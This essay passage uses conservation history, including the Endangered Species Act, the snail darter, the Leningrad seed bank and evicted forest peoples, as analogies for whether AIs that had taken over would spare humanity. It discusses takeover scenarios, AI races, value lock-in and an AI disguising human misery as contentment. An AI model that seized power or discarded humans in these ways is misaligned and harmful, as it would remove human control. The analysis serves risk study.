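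Brosi and Biber's *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act* covered 913 species listed from 1986 on, using the Fish and Wildlife Service's own scores for how threatened each one was. Petitioned species were indeed much more likely to conflict with development than species the agency chose itself. The difference was not statistically significant for species involved in lawsuits. But petitioned species were also more threatened on average than the agency's choices, which is the opposite of what the critics' argument implies.

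Brosi and Biber suspected that political worries keep the Service from proposing some species for listing, according to *Does "democracy" help the Endangered Species Act?* (Schiff 2012), a response from the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law group. An unglamorous animal in the path of a large project has few supporters and some powerful opponents, so an agency that depends on Congress for its budget has reasons to consider other species first.

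The study includes only species that were listed, so the Service had already rejected the weak petitions. It is therefore evidence that citizens and the agency choose well together, but it provides little evidence of how well citizens would choose alone.

The foundation seemed to accept the finding about threat, but suggested that many petitions are pretexts, filed by people who want to stop a project and have found a rare animal on the site. Legal Planet's *On Pretextual Listings of Species for Protection under the Endangered Species Act* (2012) defended the study. An animal gets the same protection whatever the petitioner's motive, so if the foundation was right, some species would owe their survival to people who didn't much care about them. Concern for species would then be an even poorer guide to which ones survive.

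Outsiders also affect how long a species waits to be listed under the US Endangered Species Act. *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) found that petitions and larger budgets both shortened the wait. The average wait was more than 12 years, according to *Study* (2016), the Center for Biological Diversity's press release on the paper, although the law allows about two. The island night lizard waited a little over a year, while a prairie orchid waited almost fifteen.

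Species that drew lawsuits had waited longer than others because lawyers picked the species that the Service had left waiting longest, not because lawsuits slowed the agency down. Puckett and colleagues measured the wait up to the day of the suit. By then, species whose supporters sued over a missing proposal had waited 4.19 years longer than species without a suit. For suits over a missing final rule, the gap was 0.70 years.

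By 2011 about 250 species were in the queue, roughly half of them for over twenty years. High Country News reported that the Jemez Mountains salamander had been waiting for 28 years. Conservation groups had filed more than a thousand petitions in four years and dozens of lawsuits. In settlements that year, the Service promised to decide on the whole backlog. It listed the salamander in 2013.

Being listed under the U.S. Endangered Species Act seems to help species survive a good deal. Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. They found that four species had certainly died out after gaining protection and another 22 possibly had. A further 71 listed species were extinct or possibly extinct but were last seen before they were protected. Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever,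 Intentional or Not*, gives a slightly higher figure of 32 extinctions among the roughly 1,700 species listed since 1973.

The figure of 291 is the least certain of these numbers. Greenwald and colleagues had to assume how fast listed species would have died out without the Act, which nobody can observe. Greenwald also works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Still, even half that number would be far more species than the Act has failed to save.

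### A fish that stopped a dam

In 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found an unfamiliar three-inch fish, later named the snail darter, in a stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the Tellico Dam was going to flood. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had been building the dam for years. The dam's opponents included farmers who would lose their land, trout fishermen, and Cherokee people whose ancestors' towns lay in the valley. They had run out of other legal arguments. Hiram Hill, a law student, and his professor Zygmunt Plater helped petition the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to list the fish as endangered, and the Service did so in 1975.

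In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that TVA could not complete the dam, although it was nearly finished and Congress had put over $100 million into it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". He ruled this way because he thought the statute was clear and that changing it was up to Congress, not because he had any special fondness for the darter.

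Congress did change it within months, by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which people soon called the God Squad because it can decide whether a species lives. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains how it works. The members are the secretaries of agriculture, the interior and the army, the heads of two agencies, the president's chief economic adviser, and someone from each affected state. Exempting a federal project takes at least five votes. The members must first find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of the other options, and that it matters to the region or the nation. The agency or company must also not have committed resources in a way that ruled out the alternatives.

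The new committee surprised many people in January 1979 by unanimously refusing to exempt Tellico. The members concluded that the dam wasn't worth finishing even with most of the money already spent. Its supporters in Congress then attached an exemption to a spending bill, and TVA closed the gates that November.

Biologists had used the delay to move darters to another river, and people later found more elsewhere. The Service took the fish off the list in 2022. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Yale argued that the fish was an eastern population of the stargazing darter and had never been a separate species.

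Very few people valued this fish for its own sake, yet its protection held up a large federal project for several years. Congress had passed the Act almost unanimously, but it made an exception once it could see what protecting the fish meant giving up.

### The committee and the rules in 2025 and 2026

The committee rarely met after that, and not at all between 1992 and 2026. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered it to meet at least quarterly and look for ways to speed up energy projects, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

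Its first case involved Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf of Mexico and probably numbers around fifty. In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that oil and gas activity in the Gulf was likely to jeopardise the whale, because ships would hit it. The agency proposed an alternative using technology to avoid collisions. Environmental groups sued because they thought the agency had underestimated the danger to wildlife, while Louisiana and the industry sued because they thought it had overestimated it.

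The Secretary of Defense then invoked a previously unused clause that requires the committee to grant an exemption if the secretary finds it necessary for national security. He argued that drilling might stop if the lawsuits led a court to throw out the agency's opinion, and some military bases get their fuel directly from Gulf refineries. On 31 March 2026 the committee voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activity under the federal programme in the Gulf. Members generally held that they had no discretion to refuse.

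The official order, Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), keeps the programme's existing measures to avoid or reduce harm, but for as long as the activities last, it lifts the duty not to jeopardise listed species and the ban on taking them. Environmental groups argue in their complaint (Earthjustice, *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*) that the secretary showed only that a court might someday order a halt to drilling, not that drilling and the Act irreconcilably conflict. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that in June a federal court dismissed a challenge to the Gulf analyses because the exemption overrode them. Suits against the exemption itself were still pending.

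A second change affects far more species. From 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined "harm" to include damage to habitat, and from 1981 the damage had to actually kill or injure wildlife, for instance by preventing it from breeding or feeding. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995 as a reasonable reading of the law. In 2024 the court ended the doctrine that made judges defer to agencies' reasonable readings, and the administration concluded that the definition was unlawful. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of "Harm" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) removed the definition, effective 14 September. The agencies had received about 358,000 comments and declined requests for public hearings.

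The Department of the Interior (2026) says the Act's protections remain in place while landowners' burdens fall. That is partly true, since federal agencies still have a separate duty not to destroy critical habitat, but the effect on private land could be large. Under the new reading, companies may drill, mine or log where endangered animals live so long as they don't kill or injure the animals (ABC News, *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife*, 2026). In September, a memo from the Service's director narrowed "take" further, to acts directed at a particular animal. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) calls the old definitions the backbone of the law.

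The changes have met a lot of resistance. Environmental groups sued within days of the harm rule, and 21 state attorneys general followed in September. *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (Price, 2026) reports a protest letter from former agency directors of both parties. At the end of October, *Greens sue to overturn repeal of ESA blanket rule* (Fortozo, 2026) reported another suit, over the loss of automatic protection for species newly listed as "threatened", the category below "endangered".

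That automatic protection shows how little the rules follow public opinion. The first Trump administration removed it in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in April 2024, and the second Trump administration removed it again in July 2026. Americans are very unlikely to have changed their minds about wildlife three times in seven years. The changes followed presidential elections decided mainly by other issues.

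### The seeds in Leningrad

Sometimes a small group can conserve something without any help from the law or the public. When the German army surrounded Leningrad in September 1941, the Institute of Plant Industry there held one of the world's largest seed collections. Nikolai Vavilov, the botanist who had built it on expeditions to five continents, was in a Soviet prison after falling out with the regime's favoured biologists, and he died there in 1943. The authorities had arranged to evacuate much of the Hermitage's art but gave the seeds much less attention.

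Hundreds of thousands of people in the city starved. The institute's staff stayed with tons of rice, wheat, peas and peanuts, and did not eat them. They worked in shifts to keep out rats and thieves, and burned what they could find to stop the potatoes from freezing. Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the rice, died of hunger with thousands of packets of it around him. Accounts of how many of his colleagues died range from about nine to nearly thirty. Most of the collection survived, and plant breeders went on using it for decades.

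If the average wish of people in Leningrad that winter had decided what happened to the seeds, people would understandably have eaten them. The collection survived because a few dozen people cared enormously and had the keys to the building. They were motivated by Vavilov's project to end famine, not by sympathy for plants. They also needed luck, because an official who wanted the grain badly enough could have sent soldiers for it.

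### The record as a whole

The fullest attempt to count extinctions prevented worldwide is by Bolam and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*. They gave experts the known facts about the most endangered birds and mammals and asked how likely each species was to have died out without help. The answers imply that conservation prevented between 21 and 32 bird extinctions and between 7 and 16 mammal extinctions from 1993, when the UN's biodiversity convention came into force, to 2020. Over the same years 10 birds and 5 mammals did die out, or probably did. The number of extinctions without conservation, as a multiple of the actual number, would therefore have been between

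(15 + 28) / 15 ≈ 2.9 and (15 + 48) / 15 = 4.2

These are expert judgments about something that didn't happen, and many of the experts work in conservation. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) uses firmer data, pooling 186 studies that compared places or populations where people had intervened with similar ones where they hadn't. Conservation did better than doing nothing in two thirds of the trials. In about 45% the species or habitat improved, and in another 21% it declined more slowly than it would have otherwise. People tend to study projects that somebody cared enough to fund and monitor, so a typical project may do less well.

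So conservation works fairly well where people try it, but they don't try it nearly enough. The October 2025 edition of the Red List classed 48,646 of the 172,620 assessed species as threatened, while Bolam's upper estimate is 48 species saved. The gap is very wide, although the two figures don't measure the same thing. Bolam's estimate covers only the birds and mammals closest to extinction, and birds and mammals get most of the money.

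Help has also tended to come late. Hunters killed the last known Steller's sea cows, relatives of the manatee, within thirty years of Europeans discovering them in 1741. Tens of millions of bison once lived in North America. By the late 1880s around a thousand were left, and they survived largely because a handful of ranchers had started private herds and a few wild animals remained in Yellowstone. Congress passed its first national wildlife law in 1900, when the passenger pigeon, once perhaps the most numerous bird on the continent, was almost gone from the wild. It passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. People probably felt some goodwill towards wildlife throughout, but it did little for these species until somebody organised it.

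Nobody has measured how much conservation would remain if people kept their diffuse goodwill but lost the petitioners, deadlines and courts. The best-loved animals would probably keep their donors, and species on land that nobody wants would probably fare as they do now. The heaviest losses would fall on species like the dunes sagebrush lizard, which few people love and which live on profitable land. A superintelligence with a weak preference for human survival would care about people roughly as much as most American voters care about that lizard. That kind of concern alone does not account for the 291 species that the Act may have saved, because many of them also needed somebody who cared far more than the average voter, and a law that could stop people who cared less.

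## What is left of that process when one superintelligence decides, or several do

The dunes sagebrush lizard owed its brief protection to people who could petition, sue, lose and try again under a friendlier administration. An AI takeover might leave nobody able to do that. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* divides AI futures into "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until it has all the power and everything depends on that AI's goals, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs share the power. Human conservation looks more like the second, but most of the institutions and procedures it relies on could be missing there too.

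### One owner

A single dominant AI would have no voters to please, no court above it, no rival owners and no later generation to correct its mistakes.

Losing the voters probably matters least, since American protections came and went while public support barely moved. Voters mainly supplied a general concern for wildlife, and any such concern would now have to come from the AI itself.

One of the two jobs courts do in conservation is to make officials carry out duties they have neglected. An AI with no shortage of staff or attention might not need this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is less sure. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he points out that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unlike anything else they are doing. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that an AI would slightly prefer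 to keep humans alive, know that it did, and never act on that preference.

The process also has to stop people who want to do harm. The Supreme Court gave the snail darter more protection than Congress turned out to want. A lone superintelligence would protect humans only as much as its concern for them justified at the time. That might be enough while protecting them required almost no sacrifice, but if it came to require more, humans would have no one else to appeal to.

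Losing rival owners is more serious. The few ranchers who helped save the American bison could ignore how most people regarded the animal because they had their own land. If one AI owns everything and has a 5% chance of caring about humans, humans have a 5% chance of surviving because it cares.

Rival owners also let a later generation correct a mistake. By the late 1920s the US government had killed off the wolves of Yellowstone National Park. It was able to start bringing wolves back in 1995 because Americans had changed their minds and Canada still had some. An AI that regretted getting rid of humans would have no surviving population elsewhere from which to bring them back.

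### Many preferences in one mind

Christiano replies that a single mind may itself contain some variety. In one description of a mind's kindness, he pictures the mind as an "economy of subagents" and asks what fraction of them are kind.

Suppose a mind has a thousand preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one preference is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the preferences are linked so that either all of them are kind or none are, the probability is only one in a thousand.

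The outcome for humans also depends on how the superintelligence settles conflicts between its preferences. If it divides resources in proportion to the weight of each preference, roughly as a market would, a preference for human welfare with a billionth of the weight gets about a billionth of the resources, which may be plenty for humans. If the strongest preference decides everything, roughly as in a majority vote, the preference for human welfare gets nothing. People do both. A gardener who mostly likes lettuce but is slightly fond of slugs doesn't usually give the slugs a corner of the garden, but he might if he owned a thousand gardens and could fence the slugs in without any trouble.

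Christiano allows for a mind that has already settled its conflicts, since he also counts subagents that were kind before they bargained with the others. The bargain could leave the mind with one consistent set of aims that still gives humans a little weight. But a kind preference inside an AI has nothing like the land that a bison rancher could keep people off, and it survives only if the rest of the mind continues to give it weight.

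### Payment from outside

Laws gave people who didn't care about the snail darter a reason to leave it alone. An AI with power over everything on Earth could have a similar reason to spare humans if it thought somebody elsewhere might reward or punish it.

Aliens might one day judge a superintelligence by how it had treated its makers. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have proposed that expanding civilisations are rare and young, so their light hasn't reached us yet. If so, an AI spreading out from Earth would probably meet some of them eventually, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years. A cautious AI might therefore keep humans alive as evidence of its good character, since it could reverse that decision later but couldn't undo killing humanity.

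Whether this appeals to the AI depends on how it makes decisions. If it considers only what its actions cause, it won't spare people for this reason unless it expects the aliens to find out and respond. If it believes that other AIs reason much as it does, it may treat its own choice as evidence of what they will choose. It might then spare its makers because it would rather live among AIs that spare theirs.

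The other possibility is that a civilisation that had kept control of its AIs simulates AI takeovers and rewards the simulated AIs that let people live. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare humans in case it was, since doing so would use few of its resources.

Soares doubts nearly every step of this argument. Aliens or simulators with spare resources could spend them on many things, and he sees no reason for them to pick humans over, say, giant gold obelisks. If they did want to support flourishing civilisations, they could do it with fewer resources somewhere that a hostile AI didn't already own. Simulators might reward an AI for ruthlessness instead. He also expects a superintelligence to recognise when it is in the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation of it could.

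Soares does find one version plausible, in which the AI scans people's brains, destroys their bodies and later sells the scans to aliens. This is much like ex situ conservation. A good scan might satisfy a buyer who wanted humans to exist, just as a seed usually satisfies a plant breeder. But a buyer who wanted people to live well would have to check from very far away that they did, and the AI could alter people to look contented.

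Greenblatt is more hopeful, arguing that only a tiny fraction of outside parties would need to care, as long as each spent a reasonable amount, though the AI must take at least some of these incentives seriously. A reader who replied to his notes put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. Most of that came from possible deals with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences the AI had picked up in training.

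This seems a weak substitute for law. The builders of the Tellico Dam knew that the Supreme Court existed and what it had ordered, whereas an AI would be guessing whether anyone was watching and what they wanted. A weak incentive might still be enough if sparing humans meant giving up very little, but it would be a better reason to store humans than to leave them alone.

### Gene banks and dykes

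If several AIs share power, some may care about humans and others may not. Whether one caring AI is enough depends on what it is trying to protect. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the relevant distinction in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident maintains a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so one negligent resident can flood everybody. He called this kind of flood protection a weakest-link good. He contrasted it with a best-shot good, such as shooting down a single incoming missile, where everyone is safe if one battery hits it.

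A gene bank is close to a best-shot good. The Millennium Seed Bank can protect a rare alpine plant even if every other institution ignores it. A habitable Earth is a weakest-link good, because one AI that boils the oceans ruins the planet for everyone.

Suppose there are n AIs, each with probability p of caring enough to keep some humans in a shelter. If they are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

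1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 AIs independently has a 5% chance of making a particular choice, the chance that at least one makes it is 99.4%. But if all 100 are copies of one model and make the same choice, the chance is 5%.

Now suppose that each AI has probability q of leaving the biosphere alone. The probability that all of them do is

qⁿ

With q = 99% and 100 independent AIs, this is about 37%. If they are copies, it is 99%.

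Similarity between AIs therefore makes a gene bank less likely and a habitable Earth more likely. The middle row below shows an intermediate case, in which the 100 AIs form five independent families of 20 identical copies each.

| | At least one AI keeps some humans (p = 5%) | All AIs leave the biosphere alone (q = 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent AIs | 99.4% | 37% |
| Five families of copies | 23% | 95% |
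| 100 copies of one model | 5% | 99% |

The right-hand column uses a much higher probability because an AI could leave the biosphere alone without caring about it, for instance if all its factories were on asteroids. If an AI would spare the biosphere only out of concern for humans, q would be closer to 5%. Then 100 independent AIs would have essentially no chance of all sparing it, and 100 copies of the same AI would have a 5% chance.

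The first figure can fall sharply even if the AIs aren't copies of one another. If there is a 90% chance that modern training methods leave no concern for humans in any AI, and a 10% chance that they leave some in half of them, each AI still has a 5% chance of caring. But the chance that at least one of the hundred cares is only about 10%, and adding a thousand more AIs would hardly raise it.

The gene bank isn't a pure best-shot good either. The botanists in Leningrad could save their seeds only because nobody sent soldiers to take them. An AI that sheltered a few thousand people would need either the power to defend them or neighbours who didn't want what was in the shelter. The neighbours might well be uninterested, since a small shelter on an unused asteroid wouldn't be in their way.

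### How similar are today's models?

Several groups have measured how similar language models are, though not with human survival in mind. *Utility Engineering*, the study that put exchange rates on human and AI wellbeing, also found models' preferences became more alike as they became more capable. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), pairs of models gave the same answer to 74% of questions on average. Sharing a developer raised agreement surprisingly little, from 72.2% to 76.84%.

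*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with several typical profiles of human values, based on how much weight people give to things like power, tradition and achievement. Most leading models were closest to the same profile, which is extreme compared with the human average and which people tend to approve of.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time, and scored how close the answers were in meaning. In the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where identical answers score 1. Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

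These scores are less striking than they look, because answers to the same request tend to score highly even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, where between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level they took as the original study's sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. When they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

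Other studies find more variety. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), leading models differed substantially in the values behind their clinical decisions. The paper notes that this variety does little to help a patient, who deals with whichever model the clinic uses. People ruled by a single AI would be in the same position. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer generally made similar choices when values conflicted, but that for some values the choice depended more on the individual model than on its developer.

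None of this settles much about future AIs. None of these studies measured whether a model would spare powerless people who were slightly in its way. Models could all compare time to a river and still disagree about whether to spare those people, or they could disagree about medicine and all be indifferent to human survival. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which would make the answers similar whatever the models' aims were. And the AIs that took over might be trained with methods that don't exist yet.

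The structure of the industry is probably a better guide than the questionnaires. A handful of companies train the leading models and run many copies of each. A hundred powerful AIs from such an industry would resemble the table's five families more than a hundred independent minds, and the families would have learned from much of the same human writing.

### Races between AIs

The numbers so far apply to AIs that each decide without worrying about the others. Competition could make an AI that cares about humans behave as though it didn't. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner can get one AI a much larger share, even though it gains the AIs as a group almost nothing in the long run.

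Suppose two equally strong AIs are each building industry that doubles in size every month, and one of them pauses for a month to keep the Earth habitable. By the time it resumes, its rival is twice as big. If both then grow at the same rate until they have divided all resources between them, the AI that paused ends up with a third instead of half, a loss of a sixth of the total. If both had paused, each would still have got half. A weak preference for human survival might easily justify a joint pause, but it wouldn't justify pausing alone.

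Greenblatt lists the same danger among the reasons a slight motivation to keep humans alive might not be enough. These reasons include an AI never getting around to helping, or being too impatient to accept even a short delay. He puts their combined chance at about 20%.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would bring back the problem of the single owner. AIs might also be much better than people at making agreements. Soares and Yudkowsky have suggested that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build another AI that they all trusted to represent them.

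If the AIs could make binding agreements, keeping Earth habitable might take only one AI that cared about humans, much as a gene bank needs only one willing party. That AI could offer the other 99 something in exchange for staying away from Earth, and they might accept little if none of them particularly needed the planet. The Endangered Species Act did roughly the same by binding people who didn't care about wildlife to terms that others wanted.

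But somebody has to want those terms, and weaker groups have often suffered both when stronger powers fought and when they were at peace. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter pointed out that AIs could divide up the universe peacefully and leave humans out of the negotiations. Another compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly but still took control of the people whose land they were fighting over.

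### Who would keep the preserves?

In *AI 2040*, a well-known scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. By 2036, robots have filled special industrial zones with mines and factories, and many people live in large new developments surrounded by nature. Historic and nature preserves cover the other 99% of the world, and Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025.

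*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks who would bring this about. It notes that only about 18% of the world is in nature reserves now and that governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. If people simply left for the new developments, buildings would collapse and nobody would manage the parks. Anyone who planned the preserves would have to decide whose neighbourhood to keep and whose to turn into a warehouse, and the author knows of no organisation that could do it.

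A commenter replied that advanced AI would probably need much less than 1% of the planet's surface, so land wouldn't be scarce. That may be right, but people need more than land, and factories on 1% of the surface could still heat or poison the other 99%. The scenario avoids this by moving most industry into space, which its governments can insist on. After an AI takeover, industry would move only if the AIs wanted to move it.

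### Values that don't change

Americans went from slaughtering bison to passing the Endangered Species Act in about a century, partly because people with the old attitudes died and their grandchildren saw things differently. An AI doesn't have to die, and it might take care never to change its mind.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Errors in digital copies can be corrected, so a description of the values needn't degrade. If new experiences began to alter an AI's aims, it could run an unaltered earlier version of itself and ask what that version would do, or have many slightly different versions vote. An institution with no rivals could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop a challenger from emerging.

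The argument is about what is feasible, and an AI might not want to do any of it. The paper also concedes that if AIs store their values as people do, spread across many habits and intuitions, new experiences might sometimes shift those values. It says a determined institution could probably prevent this, if necessary by forbidding certain kinds of philosophy.

Humans who had survived a takeover because an AI cared about them slightly would have more to lose than to gain if its values could change. Wildlife has gained a lot from moral change, but it started from a very low point. If the AI had a 1% chance of ceasing to care in any given century, the chance that it would still care after ten thousand years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The calculation is the same for a hundred independent AIs sharing one biosphere, because in both cases a single failure is enough to end human survival.

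Moral change would help most if the AI started out indifferent, but in that case the change might come too late, as it did for Steller's sea cow. An AI's industry could make the Earth uninhabitable in less time than hunters took to kill off the sea cows. An AI that became kinder a thousand years later could help people only if it had happened to keep some brain scans or frozen cells.

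## What changes when those kept can object, bargain or threaten

Steller's sea cows could not tell the hunters to stop, offer them anything for stopping, or threaten them with harm if they continued. People facing a superintelligence might be able to do all three. They could object by saying what they want, and they could bargain if they had something the AI wanted and could withhold it. They could also threaten the AI if they were able to harm it, though this could easily make things worse.

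Conserved animals can object, bargain and threaten a little. An elephant can refuse to walk into a crate, and its keepers will notice. People look after millions of hives because honeybees pollinate crops, but the bees can't withhold pollination to get a better hive. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves hunt rodents in the middle of the herd, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone, which is about as close to a bargain as wild animals get. The ability to do harm has mostly been bad for animals. Americans got rid of Yellowstone's wolves because wolves kill livestock and game, and the screwworm is a candidate for extinction because its larvae eat the flesh of living animals.

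### Speaking for elephants

Animals can't argue, so people sometimes argue for them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asks courts to free captive elephants and chimpanzees through habeas corpus, the procedure that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. In Colorado, it sought to have five elderly African elephants moved from the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo to a sanctuary.

The state's supreme court ruled against the group in January 2025. ABA Journal's *Animal Law* reports that the vote was 6–0 and quotes Justice Maria Berkenkotter's explanation that the decision did not depend on the court's regard for the elephants. The question was whether an elephant is a person. Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) summarises the court's conclusion that the law covers only persons, however sophisticated an animal's mind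 or social life may be. Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons* quotes the court's additional statement that every such petition by the group had failed.

The group has kept losing. Michigan's supreme court declined to hear its case for a zoo's chimpanzees, though one justice would have heard it (Coleman 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). In October 2026 a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a petition for five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh zoo. Hawaii's supreme court heard arguments about two Honolulu Zoo elephants in November (blooloop 2026, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*).

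The Pennsylvania order in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026) calls the elephants "chattels", meaning movable property. It also quotes the state's definition of a person, which includes corporations, partnerships and trusts. A corporation can't speak for itself any more than an elephant can, but it counts as a person because the people who write the laws find that useful. If an AI wrote the rules, humans' ability to argue their own case wouldn't guarantee them a hearing.

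The elephants' advocates also had to guess what their clients wanted, whereas a human in the same position could have told them. The advocates thought the animals would be happier in a sanctuary, while the zoo thought that moving them at their age would harm them. Nobody could ask Kimba, whose death the group announced in October 2026 (Holt, *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant*).

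### People removed from protected land

Conservation has long dealt with people who could object, because people used to live in many nature reserves. Estimates of how many people it has displaced in Africa alone range from under a million to more than fourteen million. These people could say exactly what they wanted, often in a language the officials spoke, so the removals are a rough test of what objecting achieves by itself.

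The Ogiek are a people of about 20,000, most of whom live in and around the Mau Forest in western Kenya, where they traditionally hunted and kept bees. The colonial government began pushing them off their land about a century ago, and they have protested for most of that time. In October 2009 the Kenya Forest Service gave them thirty days to leave, saying that the forest protects an important water supply. The Ogiek complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which took Kenya to the African Court.

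In May 2017 the court ruled that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights, including their rights to land, culture and religion. It rejected conservation as an excuse, because logging and settlement by other groups, much of it with the government's approval, had done most of the damage to the forest. In June 2022 the court ordered Kenya to pay 157.85 million shillings, then about US$1.3 million, and to give the Ogiek collective title to their land. In November 2023 rangers pulled down the homes of several hundred Ogiek in the same forest.

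The Ogiek's decades of objecting achieved very little before a court took their side, and less than one might expect afterwards. Pressure from a funder came faster in Embobut, another Kenyan forest, where the Sengwer people had complained about evictions for years. The European Union was funding a €31 million programme to protect Kenya's forests and water, and suspended it within days after guards shot a Sengwer man dead in January 2018. The evictions continued nonetheless, and guards burned more Sengwer homes in 2020.

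Kenyan officials knew what the Ogiek wanted but had other plans for the forest. Objecting helps most when the other party wants to help but is going about it badly. The record probably understates how often objections work, since a government that quietly drops a plan after residents complain leaves no court case behind. The Mau Forest is also valuable, so somebody gained by ignoring its inhabitants, whereas an AI might have far less to gain by ignoring humans.

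### Care that nobody has corrected

Objections might sway an AI with a weak preference for human welfare. It could ask people what they want, or work it out from what they have written, and adjust how it treats them.

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, gave a counterargument in 2024, when Christiano's and Soares's disagreement about kindness came up again on LessWrong. He thinks people are good at caring for one another because people who received bad care have complained about it for thousands of years and had the power to make their carers listen. Without those complaints and that power, in his view, even sincere care goes wrong. He suspects that a medieval person with a superintelligence's powers would unintentionally make the people they loved miserable.

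Deaf education is a fairly good example of this. In 1880 an international congress of teachers in Milan, nearly all of them hearing, resolved that schools should teach deaf children to speak instead of using sign language. They believed this would help the children join the rest of society. Deaf people objected for generations while schools punished pupils for signing. The congress's successor formally rejected the resolutions in 2010. By then, deaf people had organisations, university posts and laws that supported them.

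Ruthenis expects an AI's training to include much less correction of this kind, so he thinks an AI would care about humans the way humans care about animals or cultures. Somebody who loves their country would still change a great deal if they could rewrite it at will, and the result might appal other people who love it just as much. Animal lovers with the same power might make dogs more obedient or turn lions into vegetarians. An AI could likewise take apart its idea of a human and build something that had every feature it liked but wasn't human. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another entry in Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that an AI that has picked up some human values doesn't necessarily have a weak version of all of them that it would act on once its other wants were satisfied.

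One reason to think Ruthenis overstates this is that the complaints are in the training data. A model trained on the history of deaf education can learn what was wrong with the Milan congress without repeating it, although, as Soares would point out, it could know this without caring about it.

Carers can find out what powerless creatures want if they take the trouble. Researchers have put weighted doors between hens and a nest box to see how hard the birds would push, and a hen about to lay an egg will push through a surprisingly heavy one. Findings like this helped persuade the European Union to ban the old bare wire cages from 2012 and require nests, even though the hens had no power over anybody. But the research took decades, and many farmers elsewhere still use the cages because they are cheaper, so measuring a preference does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

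Ruthenis's argument, like Soares's doubts about granting wishes, is more about what kind of life people would have than whether they would survive, unless the AI had stopped counting existing people as what it cared about.

### Bargaining over zinc

Humans might not need an AI to care about them if they had something it wanted. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. Thompson asks when such an AI would stop short of taking everything, through a series of cases in which the humans' position gets progressively worse.

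In Thompson's mildest case, a human government can still punish theft, so the AI trades as long as the punishment is harsh enough and imposing it hurts humans less than being robbed. Thompson then assumes that no government can punish the AI, but that it has equally powerful rivals nearby and humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. This gives the local AI a reason to take only a moderate amount, so that the humans stay where they are.

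Write S for what it gets by taking everything in one year, T for the moderate amount it could take every year, and s for what it would get each year after the humans had fled. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. Let δ be the value the AI puts on next year's zinc as a fraction of this year's. Taking the moderate amount forever is worth T / (1 − δ), and taking everything once is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI restrains itself if

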